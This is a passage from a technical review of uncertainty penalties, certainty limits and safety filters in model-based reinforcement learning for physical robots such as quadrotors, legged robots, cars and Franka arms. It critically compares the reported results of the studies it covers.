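The standard deviation has to be calculated from the outputs before L converts them to probabilities. Two networks with outputs of −9 and −3 disagree strongly, but L turns these into probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.05, which look almost the same, so their confident average would hide the disagreement.

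On the physical vehicles, the estimates came from an ensemble of five networks. Kahn and colleagues also used *dropout*, which randomly switches off a few of a network's units for each prediction, so that one network gives a range of answers. The planner compared a fixed list of movements, 190 for a quadrotor and 49 for a model car. It ran the first step of the best-scoring movement and then planned again. Like Arruda and colleagues' box-pushing planner, it chose actions directly instead of searching for policy parameters.

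The quadrotor, a Parrot Bebop 2, had to fly around a single obstacle at 1.6 m/s using its camera. Each run started with the same six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes, and continued with five rounds of practice. Kahn and colleagues completed five runs with λ = 0 and five with λ = 2. With λ = 2, the quadrotor had substantially fewer collisions, especially at high speed, but it took longer to approach its target speed and did less well at the end. The paper shows these results in graphs, without totals.

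To protect the quadrotor, a pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the algorithm counted each intervention as a collision. Most of the recorded collisions may therefore not have been impacts, and the damage proxy depends partly on the pilot's judgement.

The car was allowed to crash at full speed, and switches on its front bumper recorded each impact. Its target speed was 1.2 m/s, and it drove for about 15 minutes in each run. With λ = 1, it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s than with λ = 0, with no clear loss in performance. With either setting, it finished almost 70% of its drives without a collision. Each setting had only two runs, so the 13% difference could easily be due to chance.

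Only λ differed between the versions, on both the quadrotor and the car. But any extra penalty on speed slows a robot down, which might reduce fast crashes even if the uncertainty estimate is meaningless. Kahn and colleagues tested this in simulation by replacing λs with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not make the simulated quadrotor safer and made it worse at its task. A constant of 100 made it much safer but much too slow. Raising the weight c didn't help either. The uncertainty term gave a better trade-off, which suggests that the estimate carried information about the surroundings. Kahn and colleagues did not repeat this control on hardware.

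They offer two explanations for the quadrotor's lower final performance. The planner doesn't actively look for better strategies, so it can get stuck in a poor one, or the networks may have overestimated their uncertainty and kept the quadrotor too cautious.

### RWM-U and MOPO-PPO

MOPO was tested on simulated robots with fixed logs. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) adapted MOPO's penalty for two walking robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. Their paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, is a revised version of *Offline Robotic World Model*. They call the dynamics model RWM-U and the search that uses it MOPO-PPO.

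RWM-U predicts the next observation 50 times per second of robot time, using the last 32 observations and actions, or 0.64 seconds of movement. For ANYmal D, each observation has 45 numbers, including the body's speed and tilt and the position, speed and torque of every joint. A recurrent network summarises this history, and five small networks, or *heads*, each use the summary to predict a mean and a variance for the next observation. The average of the five means is the prediction, which goes back into the model as the latest observation. The variance of the five means is u.

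Li and colleagues trained the model on its own predictions to limit compounding errors. It predicts eight steps in a row, using each prediction as input for the next, and training reduces the average error over all eight. The model also predicts contacts and failures, and an imagined attempt ends when it predicts a failure.

The five heads share one recurrent network, so the ensemble needs less compute than five separate models, but the heads are less independent. If the network's summary omits something important, all five heads lack it, and their agreement may be misleading.

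The search maximises r − λu with PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy through many small updates and limits how much each one can change its behaviour. In every round, 4,096 imagined robots move for up to 100 steps, or two seconds. Over 2,500 rounds, they take up to about a billion steps, or roughly 5,700 hours of movement, which gives the search many chances to find the model's mistakes. The model itself learned from 6 million logged transitions, or about 33 hours.

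### Too little penalty and too much

Li and colleagues trained policies with several values of λ and tested them outside the model. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies had high predicted returns, but the robots collided with things or could not walk at all. With λ at 2.0 or above, the robots stood still or made only small, ineffective movements. With λ = 1.0, predicted return rose steadily, uncertainty stayed under control, and the robots walked well.

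The rewards help explain why a strong penalty stops the robot. Following the commanded speed and turning rate earns at most 1.5 per step, so standing still loses at most that much. Ignoring smaller terms such as energy use, standing still is better at λ = 2 whenever walking adds more than 0.75 to u per step. At λ = 0.2, walking would have to add more than 7.5.

The physical robots behaved the same way. At λ = 0.2, ANYmal D and the G1 had unstable gaits and frequent collisions. At λ = 1.0 they walked stably, and at λ = 2.0 they stood still or barely moved. Because only λ differed between these policies, the comparison is the most direct hardware evidence that an uncertainty penalty can prevent the failures caused by model exploitation.

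Li and colleagues show the hardware comparison in photographs and videos, but neither the main text nor the appendix counts the falls or collisions at each λ. The project page from ETH Zurich describes the same behaviour in words. Without fall counts and the number of trials, readers can't tell how often a policy with λ = 1.0 fell. The lowest λ tested on hardware was 0.2, so the comparison also doesn't show what happens without a penalty.

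A middle value of λ produced a useful walk on these two robots, unlike in the earlier example with three policies. The useful range was fairly narrow, since 0.5 was too low and 2.0 was too high, and it would probably differ for another robot or another way of scaling u.

Finding that range on hardware would mean running some policies that make the robot fall. Starting with a high λ and lowering it gradually would be safer, but the robot's behaviour could still change abruptly from standing still to falling. Li and colleagues could first try different values in a simulator. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023) argues that tuning without a simulator is often infeasible, and therefore treats performance at default settings as highly relevant. None of the five algorithms in that benchmark penalises the uncertainty of a dynamics model, so it provides no further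 evidence about λ.

Li and colleagues also compared MOPO-PPO with other algorithms in simulation, using a robot arm and the two walking robots. The most similar algorithm, MBPO-PPO, uses the same search without a penalty. MOPO-PPO did better, especially at walking, where the unpenalised methods led to falls and collisions. But MBPO-PPO used an earlier version of the model without the five heads, so the penalty was not the only difference between the two methods.

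The comparison with MOPO shows that a penalty alone was not enough. Li and colleagues gave MOPO the same RWM-U model and the same kind of penalty, but with SAC, a search algorithm that relies more heavily on learned estimates of future reward than their own. MOPO was competitive on the arm but much weaker on the walking robots.

### Mixing real and simulated data

For the main hardware test, Li and colleagues varied how much of the log came from the physical ANYmal D. The robot collected the real data using a walking policy trained in simulation. Before each movement, software estimated where the robot would end up and chose another command if that position was outside a rectangular safety area.

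| Training data or comparison policy | Normalised score on ANYmal D |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 simulated transitions | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| 800,000 simulated, 200,000 real | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| 600,000 simulated, 400,000 real | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| 400,000 simulated, 600,000 real | 0.59 ± 0.04 |
| Policy that collected the data | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| Policy trained online in a simulator, without a learned model | 0.88 ± 0.01 |

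The best mixture scored 0.91, slightly higher than the 0.88 of the policy trained online in a carefully tuned simulator. It also clearly beat the policy that had collected the data. These scores show that the whole method can compete with standard practice. They are weak evidence about the penalty's effect, because the table has no version without the penalty and the online policy differed in its data, model and training.

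Too much real data made the robot perform worse and fail more often. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the real log, which contained few risky movements or failures. The recordings Singh used also contained few of either. A simulator is the safest place to collect examples of failure.

The two lowest scores may have another explanation. According to the appendix, the real data totals about one hour, or 200,000 transitions, but the last two mixtures contain two and three times as many. If they reused the same hour of data, the model would have been trained on fewer distinct transitions as well as fewer failures. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

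### A rerun in simulation

In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) reran MOPO-PPO with a simulated ANYmal D. They had to rebuild the offline version because the released code covers only online training and the original data are not public. Their log also contained about 6 million transitions.

With two differently trained models, Zymla and colleagues found that policies trained without a penalty earned more imagined reward (reward in the model) but visited states where the model was less certain. As the penalty weight λ increased, the uncertainty, the imagined reward, and the gap between imagined and simulated reward all fell. Only λ varied for each model, so the result supports the claim that the penalty reduces model exploitation.

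A smaller gap between predicted and real return does not necessarily mean a better or safer policy. In the three-policy example, the gap is 120 for the run that falls, 5 for the brisk walk and 2 for the shuffle. Choosing the policy with the smallest gap would avoid the fall but miss the best policy, the brisk walk. Even a robot that stands still can have a small gap, because its return is easy to predict. Zymla and colleagues report rewards but not falls, and they ran no trials on hardware.

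They also tested the RWM-U model that Li and colleagues had released. On their own data, its predictions were no better than always guessing the average observation, while the models they had trained themselves did much better. They checked that a mismatch in data formats had not caused this. The released model may still work on data like Li and colleagues', which came from different policies and simulations. Because it predicted their own data so poorly, they could confirm the effect of λ only with the models they had trained.

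Their paper is mainly about a different use of uncertainty. While training a model, they ended each sequence of predictions once the heads disagreed too much, so early training focused on short sequences. This matched the accuracy of the standard method with 72% fewer prediction steps. When they repeated the training with the same sequence lengths but without checking the uncertainty, the model was just as accurate. The benefit came from gradually lengthening the sequences, and the uncertainty estimate was a convenient way to find the schedule. Like Kahn and colleagues' constant penalty, this kind of control can show whether a benefit comes from the uncertainty estimate itself or from whatever the estimate changes.

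### MOReL on a robot arm

Li and colleagues describe their work as, to their knowledge, the first successful use of offline model-based learning on a physical robot. Three years earlier, however, Zhou, Ke and colleagues had run MOReL on a Franka arm in *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022). They collected their data with a hand-written controller that usually succeeded, because they considered random movements unsafe for the hardware.

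They compared MOReL with three methods that have no dynamics model and no uncertainty estimate. The simplest, behaviour cloning, copies the actions in the log. The other two, AWAC and IQL, estimate how much reward each action will lead to and favour the better ones. The arm had to reach a position, slide a heavy glass lid across a table, lift it, and pick it up and place it on a chopping board. For each method, the table gives the best score across four ways of representing the robot's states and actions:

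| Task | Behaviour cloning | MOReL | AWAC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.924 | 0.917 | 0.925 | 0.904 |
| Slide | 0.681 | 0.629 | 0.732 | 0.767 |
| Lift | 0.823 | 0.678 | 0.863 | 0.880 |
| Pick and place | 0.818 | 0.750 | 0.735 | 0.601 |

MOReL ranked second on picking and placing, third on reaching, where the differences were too small to matter, and last on sliding and lifting. Its average was the lowest of the four methods. With a log of mostly successful movements, MOReL's protection against model errors gave it little advantage over copying those movements.

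When Zhou and colleagues added data from the sliding and pick-and-place tasks, MOReL's lifting score rose from 0.678 to 0.896, slightly above the best score in the table. They suggest that any realistic data can improve a dynamics model, whichever task it comes from. In another test, they removed every sliding attempt that began in the middle of the table and then started the arm there. MOReL scored 0.793, compared with 0.776 with the full data, so removing those attempts did no visible harm.

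These comparisons don't show whether MOReL's pessimism helped or hurt, because the methods differ in almost every respect and Zhou and colleagues also added a term to MOReL that rewards it for copying the logged actions. They used the MOReL team's implementation, whose released version reportedly lacks the HALT state, so the experiments may not have tested the rule the theory describes.

In the trials, predicted return was a poor guide to real performance. Most MOReL policies appeared to finish training successfully, judging by their reward in the learned model. But Zhou and colleagues found that, whatever the method, policies that had finished training successfully did not necessarily do better on the arm than those that hadn't.

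The study also recorded violent crashes, which are a closer measure of real damage than low scores are. Each method was tested on 16 combinations of task and representation. MOReL, AWAC and IQL each crashed in two, and behaviour cloning in none. All six crashes happened when the policy chose joint positions directly, which lets a single bad output move the arm a long way. There were no crashes in the 32 combinations where the policy chose a change from the current position. Zhou and colleagues compare choosing changes in position to keeping the policy within a small region around its current state, a physical restriction that doesn't depend on any estimate of uncertainty.

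## Physical robots held to certainty limits

A certainty limit is tight where the robot has little data and loosens as it collects more, whereas a limit on the size of each movement, like the one on Zhou and colleagues' arm, is the same everywhere. Researchers have tried certainty limits on physical robots at several points in the learning process, from choosing a controller's settings to the last check before a motor turns.

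### Limits on the controller's settings

SafeOpt, the cautious form of Bayesian optimisation, originally treated any controller setting θ that scored below a minimum as unsafe. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, separated safety from performance, because a controller can follow its path closely on average and still overshoot or demand too much of the motors. Their version solves this problem:

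maximise f(θ) subject to gᵢ(θ) ≥ 0 for every i

Here f measures performance and each gᵢ measures a physical margin over the whole attempt, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. Nobody knows these functions in advance, and each measurement takes a noisy experiment on the robot. The search works like this:

1. An engineer supplies at least one setting that is known to be safe. It may perform poorly, and often comes from a simulation.
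2. The robot runs that setting, and the algorithm fits Gaussian processes to f and to every gᵢ.
3. The algorithm treats a setting as safe if μᵢ(θ) − βσᵢ(θ) ≥ 0 for every i, where μᵢ is the predicted margin, σᵢ is its standard deviation and β sets the degree of caution.
4. From the safe settings, the algorithm picks an uncertain one that might be the best or might show that more settings are safe. The robot runs it, and the search returns to step 2.

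The version in the proofs also relies on a limit to how quickly each gᵢ can change between neighbouring settings.

Suppose β is 2 and the predicted clearance from a wall is 0.5 m. With a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the cautious estimate is 0.3 m and the setting passes, but a standard deviation of 0.3 m lowers the estimate to −0.1 m and the setting fails. As in Safe PILCO, uncertainty matters only in relation to a physical limit, so the robot may try a very uncertain setting if the predicted clearance is large enough.

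The right β depends on how many attempts the robot will make. If the Gaussian process is correct, a setting that barely passes at β = 2 has a 2.3% chance of violating the limit. Over 30 independent attempts with such settings, the chance of at least one violation is about 50%. Keeping that chance at 5% would require a β of about 2.9. Berkenkamp and colleagues aim for safety with high probability over the whole sequence of experiments, which is a stricter requirement than safety on each attempt.

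SafeOpt can reach only settings that it can connect to the starting ones through other safe settings. If the best controller lies beyond a band of settings that crash the robot, the search never finds it. For a fragile robot, that loss of performance is probably worth accepting.

Berkenkamp and colleagues used the algorithm to tune linear and nonlinear control laws on a quadrotor, and report that it did so safely. They also gave the Gaussian processes flying speed as an input, so results at one speed could guide the choice of settings at another. These flights show that a search with a safety margin can improve a real controller. Measuring how many failures the margin prevents would require matching flights without it, some of which would probably end in a crash.

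Fröhlich, Zeilinger and Klenske (2020), in *Cautious Bayesian Optimization for Efficient and Scalable Policy Search*, limit the uncertainty itself. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation tends to try extreme settings early on, which can damage the robot and reveal little about the best setting. Engineers often have a reasonable controller already, from a simulation or a demonstration, and only want to improve it. Fröhlich and colleagues therefore allow a new setting only if

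σ(θ) ≤ γσ_f

where σ(θ) is the uncertainty about the setting's score, σ_f is the uncertainty before any data, and γ is between 0 and 1. This is a certainty constraint with κ = γσ_f. At γ = 1 it has no effect.

After a single attempt with little measurement noise, the permitted region is a ball around the setting that the robot has tried. For a common type of Gaussian process, its radius is

r₀ = ℓ√(−ln(1 − γ²))

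where ℓ is roughly the distance over which the score changes noticeably. The radius is 0.54ℓ for γ = 0.5 and 1.29ℓ for γ = 0.9. Each further attempt adds another ball, so the region grows along the path of the search.

If the score J can't change faster than some rate L, the radius also limits how bad the next attempt can be:

J(next setting) ≥ J(nearest setting already tried) − r₀L

If a controller scores 60 and L is 20 points per ℓ, the next attempt should score at least 49 with γ = 0.5 and at least 34 with γ = 0.9. In practice L is unknown, and Fröhlich and colleagues suggest estimating it from the steepest slope of the fitted Gaussian process. If a robot walks well until one parameter passes a critical value and then falls, its score drops much more steeply there than the earlier attempts would suggest.

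This constraint doesn't account for physical limits. If one setting made the robot fall, nearby settings have low uncertainty and therefore satisfy the constraint. Only their low predicted scores steer the search away from them, whereas SafeOpt would exclude them if one of its constraints covered falls. However, the engineer doesn't have to define what is unsafe, and the method can handle more than 100 parameters, which is impractical for SafeOpt because it searches a grid.

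Fröhlich and colleagues report good results on a range of problems, including transferring a policy from simulation to an inverted pendulum. They argue that the method reduces damage because it keeps each new setting close to earlier ones, which is plausible if the robot's behaviour changes gradually with its settings.

### Limits on the use of the model

In *Learning to Race in Minutes*, Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026) used Infoprop's limit on imagined attempts to teach the Mini Wheelbot, a small robot that balances like a unicycle, to race around a fixed track. The robot turns partly through gyroscopic effects and partly through contact with the ground, which is hard to simulate. They used no physics simulator.

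A person first drove the robot around the track with a joystick for one minute to start the data log. A predictive controller that approximates planning ahead with a physics model kept the robot upright. A computing cluster then trained the dynamics model and the policy while the robot collected more data, so the training kept up with the driving. Because the robot only estimates its own state, the model received a short history of estimates and motor commands instead of a single state.

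The robot learned to take corners within the first five minutes of driving and completed its first lap after six. After seven or eight minutes it could complete several laps, though it still wobbled in tight turns. It reached its best performance after 11 minutes.

| | Predictive controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 0.15 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Top speed | 0.33 m/s | 0.97 m/s |

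The learned policy completed more than three times as many laps as the predictive controller and stayed closer to the centre of the track. The comparison somewhat favours the learned policy, since the predictive controller was not designed for racing.

It is unclear whether the certainty limit protected the robot. The reward included a penalty for crashing or leaving the track, but Subhasish and colleagues do not report how often either happened. They describe a single training run and did not train a version without the limit. In Eisele and colleagues' simulations, a similar limit was not enough to keep the robot safe, so some falls during training would not be surprising.

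The trial shows that limiting the model's use doesn't have to make a robot slow. The final policy takes corners fast by letting the robot slip in a controlled way, which the predictive controller doesn't do. A certainty limit can allow slipping once the log contains enough of it for the model to predict, even if slipping makes a crash more likely.

### Limits on exploration

A robot that stays where its model is certain may never collect the data it needs to improve. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this by setting a minimum uncertainty instead of a maximum. Before each attempt, their algorithm looks for the policy with the highest predicted return that meets two conditions:

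- Jc(π, fₘ) ≤ d − Δ for every sampled model f₁, …, f_M
- Ju(π) ≥ dᵤ

Jc is the expected safety cost of an attempt, such as its collision energy, and d is the most the engineer will accept. Δ is an extra margin. Ju is the total uncertainty along the predicted path, and dᵤ is the minimum.

The safety condition has to hold in every sampled model. Suppose d − Δ is 15 and five models predict safety costs of 4, 5, 6, 8 and 32 for a policy. The average is 11, so a limit on the average would allow the policy. Applying the limit to every model excludes it, because in one plausible model the car hits the obstacle hard, at a cost of 32.

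The minimum on uncertainty makes each attempt informative. If the policy with the highest return already visits enough uncertain states, the minimum has no effect. Otherwise the robot gives up some return to learn more, but it can only choose among policies that pass the safety condition. When no safe policy reaches the minimum, the algorithm stops exploring and runs the policy with the highest return.

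For Gaussian processes, Vignola and colleagues prove that the real safety cost stays within d on every attempt with high probability. The argument has three steps:

1. If the algorithm draws enough models at random, at least one of them is probably within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. Nobody needs to know which one it is.
2. A policy's expected cost in that model differs from its real expected cost by at most Δ = ζ√n·T²C/σ, for n state variables, T steps, a maximum cost of C per step and noise with standard deviation σ.
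3. A policy that passes in every model also passes in the close one, where it costs at most d − Δ. Its real expected cost is therefore at most d.

The proof relies on assumptions that are hard to meet in practice. The engineer must know how far the initial model can be from the true dynamics, and at least one policy must be safe under all dynamics within that distance.

The margin can also be as large as the highest possible total cost. With one state variable, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and noise of 0.1, a ζ of 0.001 gives a Δ of 100, which equals that maximum. A ζ of 0.0001 reduces Δ to 10, but fewer random models are close enough. If a model has a 1% chance of being close enough in one state variable, about 300 samples give 95% confidence that at least one is close. With seven independent state variables and the same 1% chance for each, this takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ samples. Vignola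 and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is conservative. They used 30 samples in their simulations with Gaussian processes. On hardware, they used an ensemble of five neural networks, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

The hardware was a fast remote-controlled car that had to drive to a target behind a pile of tyres. It made 60 decisions per second, using measurements from a motion-capture system. A safe but mediocre policy first collected 25,000 transitions, or about seven minutes of driving, to train the initial model. The car then practised for 75 attempts in each of three runs.

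The safety cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions with the tyres. This is one of the better proxies for damage in these trials because a hard impact counts for more than a light touch. The budget of 15 allowed minor contact. In the comparison version, the limit applied to the average of the five networks' cost estimates. Both versions started with the same model and the same estimates of future reward and cost.

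The full method earned more reward than the initial policy and kept the cost within the limit throughout. The version that used the average had higher collision costs during training. The two versions differed only in how they used the ensemble for safety, so the comparison is good evidence that accounting for model uncertainty reduced harmful collisions. The size of the reduction is hard to judge because the results are graphs of three runs, without collision counts.

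The safety limit applies to the expected cost of an attempt, so a policy that usually avoids the tyres but occasionally hits them at full speed could satisfy it, as in the earlier example of randomly mixed policies.

In simulation, performance fell only slightly. On five benchmark tasks, the full method earned about as much reward as the version that used the average. On a simulated cart-pole, larger ensembles stayed further from the safety limit and performed slightly worse. The hardware trial did not test the minimum on uncertainty separately, but in a simulated pendulum task this minimum led to faster learning than exploring for a fixed number of attempts.

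### Blocking uncertain actions on a robot arm

A limit on single actions can protect the robot no matter what chooses them, even a person with a joystick. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a filter that applies such a limit to robots that rely on cameras. UNISafe uses a *world model*, a neural network that compresses each set of images into a short list of numbers, z, and predicts how z will change.

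Earlier filters of this kind learned to recognise failures from labelled examples and searched for actions that avoid them, but they had no protection against the model's mistakes. In one simulated example, the training data never showed a car entering a dangerous area. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the car's predicted position jumped to a safe place outside the area. A filter based on that prediction would let the car drive in.

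Seo and colleagues therefore treat high uncertainty as a kind of failure. The filter gives each predicted state a margin:

margin = min{ℓ(z), c(κ − u)}

Here ℓ(z) is negative for a recognised failure, u is the uncertainty of the predicted step, κ is the threshold and c is a positive constant. The margin is negative if either part is. The value V of a state is, apart from discounting, the lowest margin the robot will meet even if it does its best to avoid trouble:

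V(now) = min{margin now, the highest V it can reach at the next step}

The robot carries out the proposed action if it leads to a state with V above a small positive number. Otherwise, a backup policy that the filter learned entirely inside the world model takes over. Because V accounts for future states, the backup can act before the robot reaches an uncertain state.

The uncertainty u is the entropy of an ensemble's combined prediction of the next z, minus the average entropy of its networks' separate predictions. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and u is zero. If they predict narrow distributions in different places, the combined prediction is much wider than any of them, and u is large.

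For the physical trial, Seo and colleagues set the threshold κ using 30 recorded attempts kept out of training. They chose it so that, in at least 90% of similar attempts, at least 90% of the steps should fall below it. This controls false alarms in familiar situations but doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch unfamiliar ones.

A simulated version of the task gives the clearest picture of the filter's costs. A robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The results come from 1,000 random starting positions:

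| What the filter avoids | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Recognised failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Recognised failures and epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Recognised failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding epistemic uncertainty to the filter cut failures by a third compared with filtering for recognised failures alone, but the filter also replaced about five times as many actions and left more attempts unfinished. The measure in the last row, which doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, had the lowest failure rate, but more than a quarter of its attempts ran out of time.

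A physical Franka arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data contained 480 successful attempts, 90 failures and 150 random movements without contact. In a demonstration, a person controlled the arm remotely. The filter allowed careful tilting and pulling but intervened when the person tried erratic movements.

Seo and colleagues then replayed the commands from 50 attempts in which the tower had collapsed, once with each filter. UNISafe had a lower failure rate than the filter for recognised failures, although the paper shows the rates only in a graph. The two filters differ in whether uncertain predictions count as failures, so the comparison isolates the effect of the certainty constraint, which the UPSi benchmarks did not do.

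All 50 recordings ended in a collapse, however, so they can't show how often UNISafe would interrupt an attempt that was going well. Replay also differs from normal operation, where a person or a policy would adjust the remaining commands after the filter changed a movement. Replayed commands stay the same, so they no longer match the arm's position.

UNISafe also halts the arm if even the backup action is too uncertain, so that a person can take over. The filter kept working when the colour of the target block changed moderately, and halted the arm when the camera images differed strongly from the training data. Stopping is sensible for an arm beside a wooden tower, but a walking robot that stops mid-stride may fall.

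### Stopping on risk, on uncertainty or on both

UNISafe's filter learns from a fixed log. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, tested a filter while a physical Franka arm was learning a task. The arm had to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot on a motherboard. An event counted as unsafe if the arm entered a forbidden area of the board or pressed too hard.

Their method doesn't use a dynamics model. A neural network called the *safety critic* takes the camera images, the robot's state and the proposed action as input, and estimates both the risk of a future violation and how uncertain that risk is. If the risk is at least 0.65 or the uncertainty is at least 0.45, a recovery policy takes over and moves the arm away from danger. Control returns to the learning policy once its proposed actions pass both tests.

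The critic gets both figures from a single network. For every action, it outputs a prediction m, which determines the risk, and three numbers ν, α and β that determine the uncertainty:

epistemic uncertainty = β/(ν(α − 1))

The term β/(α − 1) is the expected noise in the training targets, and ν works like a count of the evidence behind m. Uncertainty falls as ν grows, much as an average becomes more precise with more measurements. With expected noise of 1.2, a ν of 2 gives an uncertainty of 0.6 and triggers recovery, while a ν of 4 gives 0.3 and does not.

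During training, the network's penalty is its error multiplied by 2ν + α, so a wrong prediction is penalised more if the network also outputs strong evidence for it. But the penalty applies only to actions in the training data, and the network still has to generalise to unfamiliar ones. To check this generalisation, Shithil and Liu trained critics on 20, 100 and 200 failures from one region where the connector tended to get stuck. The uncertainty on 50 new failures from that region fell as the training data increased.

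For the main comparison, each method trained in three separate sessions of three hours. Shithil and Liu counted unsafe events throughout every session, then tested the final policy 50 times. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the three sessions:

| What triggers recovery | Success of final policy | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 56 ± 7 |
| Risk, from a standard critic | 0.68 ± 0.04 | 35 ± 3 |
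| Risk, from SEVI's critic | 0.66 ± 0.04 | 32 ± 5 |
| Risk or uncertainty, from SEVI's critic | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 15 ± 4 |

Without a filter, the robot had an unsafe event about every three minutes. Stopping on risk alone lengthened the interval to nearly six minutes, and stopping on either risk or uncertainty lengthened it to 12. The methods in the last two rows use the same type of critic and the same recovery policy, so comparing them isolates the effect of the uncertainty limit, which prevented about half of the remaining unsafe events.

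Shithil and Liu also tested a version that stopped on uncertainty alone. They plot its results for USB insertion but report a number only for all three of their tasks combined, two of which were simulated. Stopping on either risk or uncertainty led to 31.1% fewer unsafe events than stopping on uncertainty alone, and 23.5% fewer than stopping on risk alone. This implies totals of about 479 events for either signal, 626 for risk alone and 695 for uncertainty alone. Overall, uncertainty was therefore the weaker signal when used alone, as would be expected if some dangerous actions were also familiar. But USB insertion contributes only 15 of the 479 events, so the totals are weak evidence about which signal works better on the physical robot.

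In this trial, the final policy trained with the uncertainty limit succeeded more often than the unfiltered one, perhaps because the robot spent less of its practice stuck or violating constraints. After 175 minutes in a single session with each method, insertions took 7.6 seconds with the filter that used both signals and 11.4 seconds with the standard critic. Each safety check took 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 8.2 for an ensemble of five critics. Either would have been fast enough, since the arm made only ten decisions per second.

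In a further test, Shithil and Liu kept the learning policy fixed and tried two recovery movements, one for unwanted contact and one for a stuck connector. Adding the uncertainty limit reduced unsafe events with both movements, from 32 to 16 with the first and from 33 to 15 with the second, averaged over three runs.

An extra trigger also gives the recovery policy more chances to take over, which might reduce unsafe events even if the uncertainty estimate carried little information. A risk-only filter with a lower threshold would test this, much as Kahn and colleagues tested their uncertainty term by replacing it with a constant. Shithil and Liu report that changing both thresholds by up to 20% changed the success rate on USB insertion by less than 5%, but they give no unsafe-event counts for those runs.

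The filter also needed failures to learn from. Setting its thresholds took 50 successful and 50 failed attempts, in addition to the failures used to train the critic and 200 demonstrations of recovery near the edge of failure. Over three sessions, adding the uncertainty limit prevented about 51 more unsafe events than limiting risk alone, roughly as many as the failures used to set the thresholds. Those failures don't cancel the benefit, because a person can stage a failure more gently than a learning robot would and the critic can be reused. However, the event counts leave out part of the wear on the robot.

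The critic worked less well in unfamiliar conditions. In separate tests, it detected 82% of unsafe attempts under normal conditions, but only 57% after Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. It still did better than the alternatives they tested, which detected between 40% and 54%.

### When the backup causes the accident

A filter can help only if its fallback behaviour is safer than the behaviour it interrupts. *SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) combines a hand-written backup controller with an ensemble of policies that learn to handle laboratory glassware by copying human demonstrations. The backup takes over when the policies' proposed actions disagree for most of a short period. The physical trial was a demonstration in which a Franka arm picked up and placed objects, without counts of successes or accidents.

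In simulation, switching raised the success rate for picking and placing from 63.7% to 98.3% with an ensemble of five. Each figure comes from three sets of 100 attempts. For inserting a vial into a rack, switching raised the success rate from 55.0% to 67.3% with an ensemble of ten, but it did not reduce the rate of accidents, which Jones and colleagues define as dropping an object or tilting it by more than 45 degrees. With switching, accidents occurred in 23% to 35% of insertion attempts, depending on the ensemble and the threshold. The vial often toppled out of the rack after the robot released it at a slight angle, and the backup couldn't undo that. In the simplest task, lifting an object, the backup sometimes took over at a bad moment and knocked the object over.

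## Measurements of whether model uncertainty tracks error and danger

The penalties, limits and filters described so far all rely on the model's uncertainty estimate. That estimate can be informative in three separate ways:

- Ranking: the model is more uncertain about predictions with larger errors.
- Size: the errors are about as large as the uncertainty implies.
- Danger: the model is more uncertain where the robot may come to harm.

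Suppose a model's predictions for three steps are wrong by 1, 2 and 3 cm, and its uncertainty estimates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 cm. The estimates rank the errors correctly but are ten times too small. If the 1 cm error makes the robot miss the edge of a stair and fall, the uncertainty is also lowest where the danger is greatest. An uncertainty penalty depends mostly on the ranking because it is used to compare policies, but a safety margin in centimetres also requires estimates of the right size.

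### Do larger uncertainties mean larger errors?

Lu, Ball and colleagues compared six uncertainty measures in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The measures included MOPO's (the largest standard deviation that any network predicts), MOReL's (the largest disagreement between any two networks) and the standard deviation of the whole ensemble's combined prediction, which covers both noise and disagreement.

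They first trained models on one D4RL log and tested them on logs that other policies had collected with the same simulated robot. A harder test used model exploitation itself. They trained policies without a penalty, picked the five whose predicted returns were most inflated, and replayed each imagined step in the true simulator to measure the model's error. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that the uncertainty puts the errors in exactly the right order and 0 means that the two are unrelated:

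| Measure | Half-cheetah, other logs | Half-cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other logs | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO's | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| MOReL's | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Combined standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The variance of the combined prediction did about as well as its standard deviation. The other two measures, which depend on the exact shape of each network's predicted distribution, had correlations between −0.02 and 0.50.

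For the half-cheetah, the ranking was worst on the policies it is most important for a penalty to catch. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.82 means about 19% of pairs are in the wrong order, and 0.61 means about 28% are. The correlation did not drop in this way for the hopper.

MOPO's measure did better than its theory would suggest, even though it uses only the noise that each network predicts. But any measure that takes the largest of several values tends to grow as networks are added, so a λ tuned for five networks may be wrong for ten. The combined standard deviation changed much less with the number of networks.

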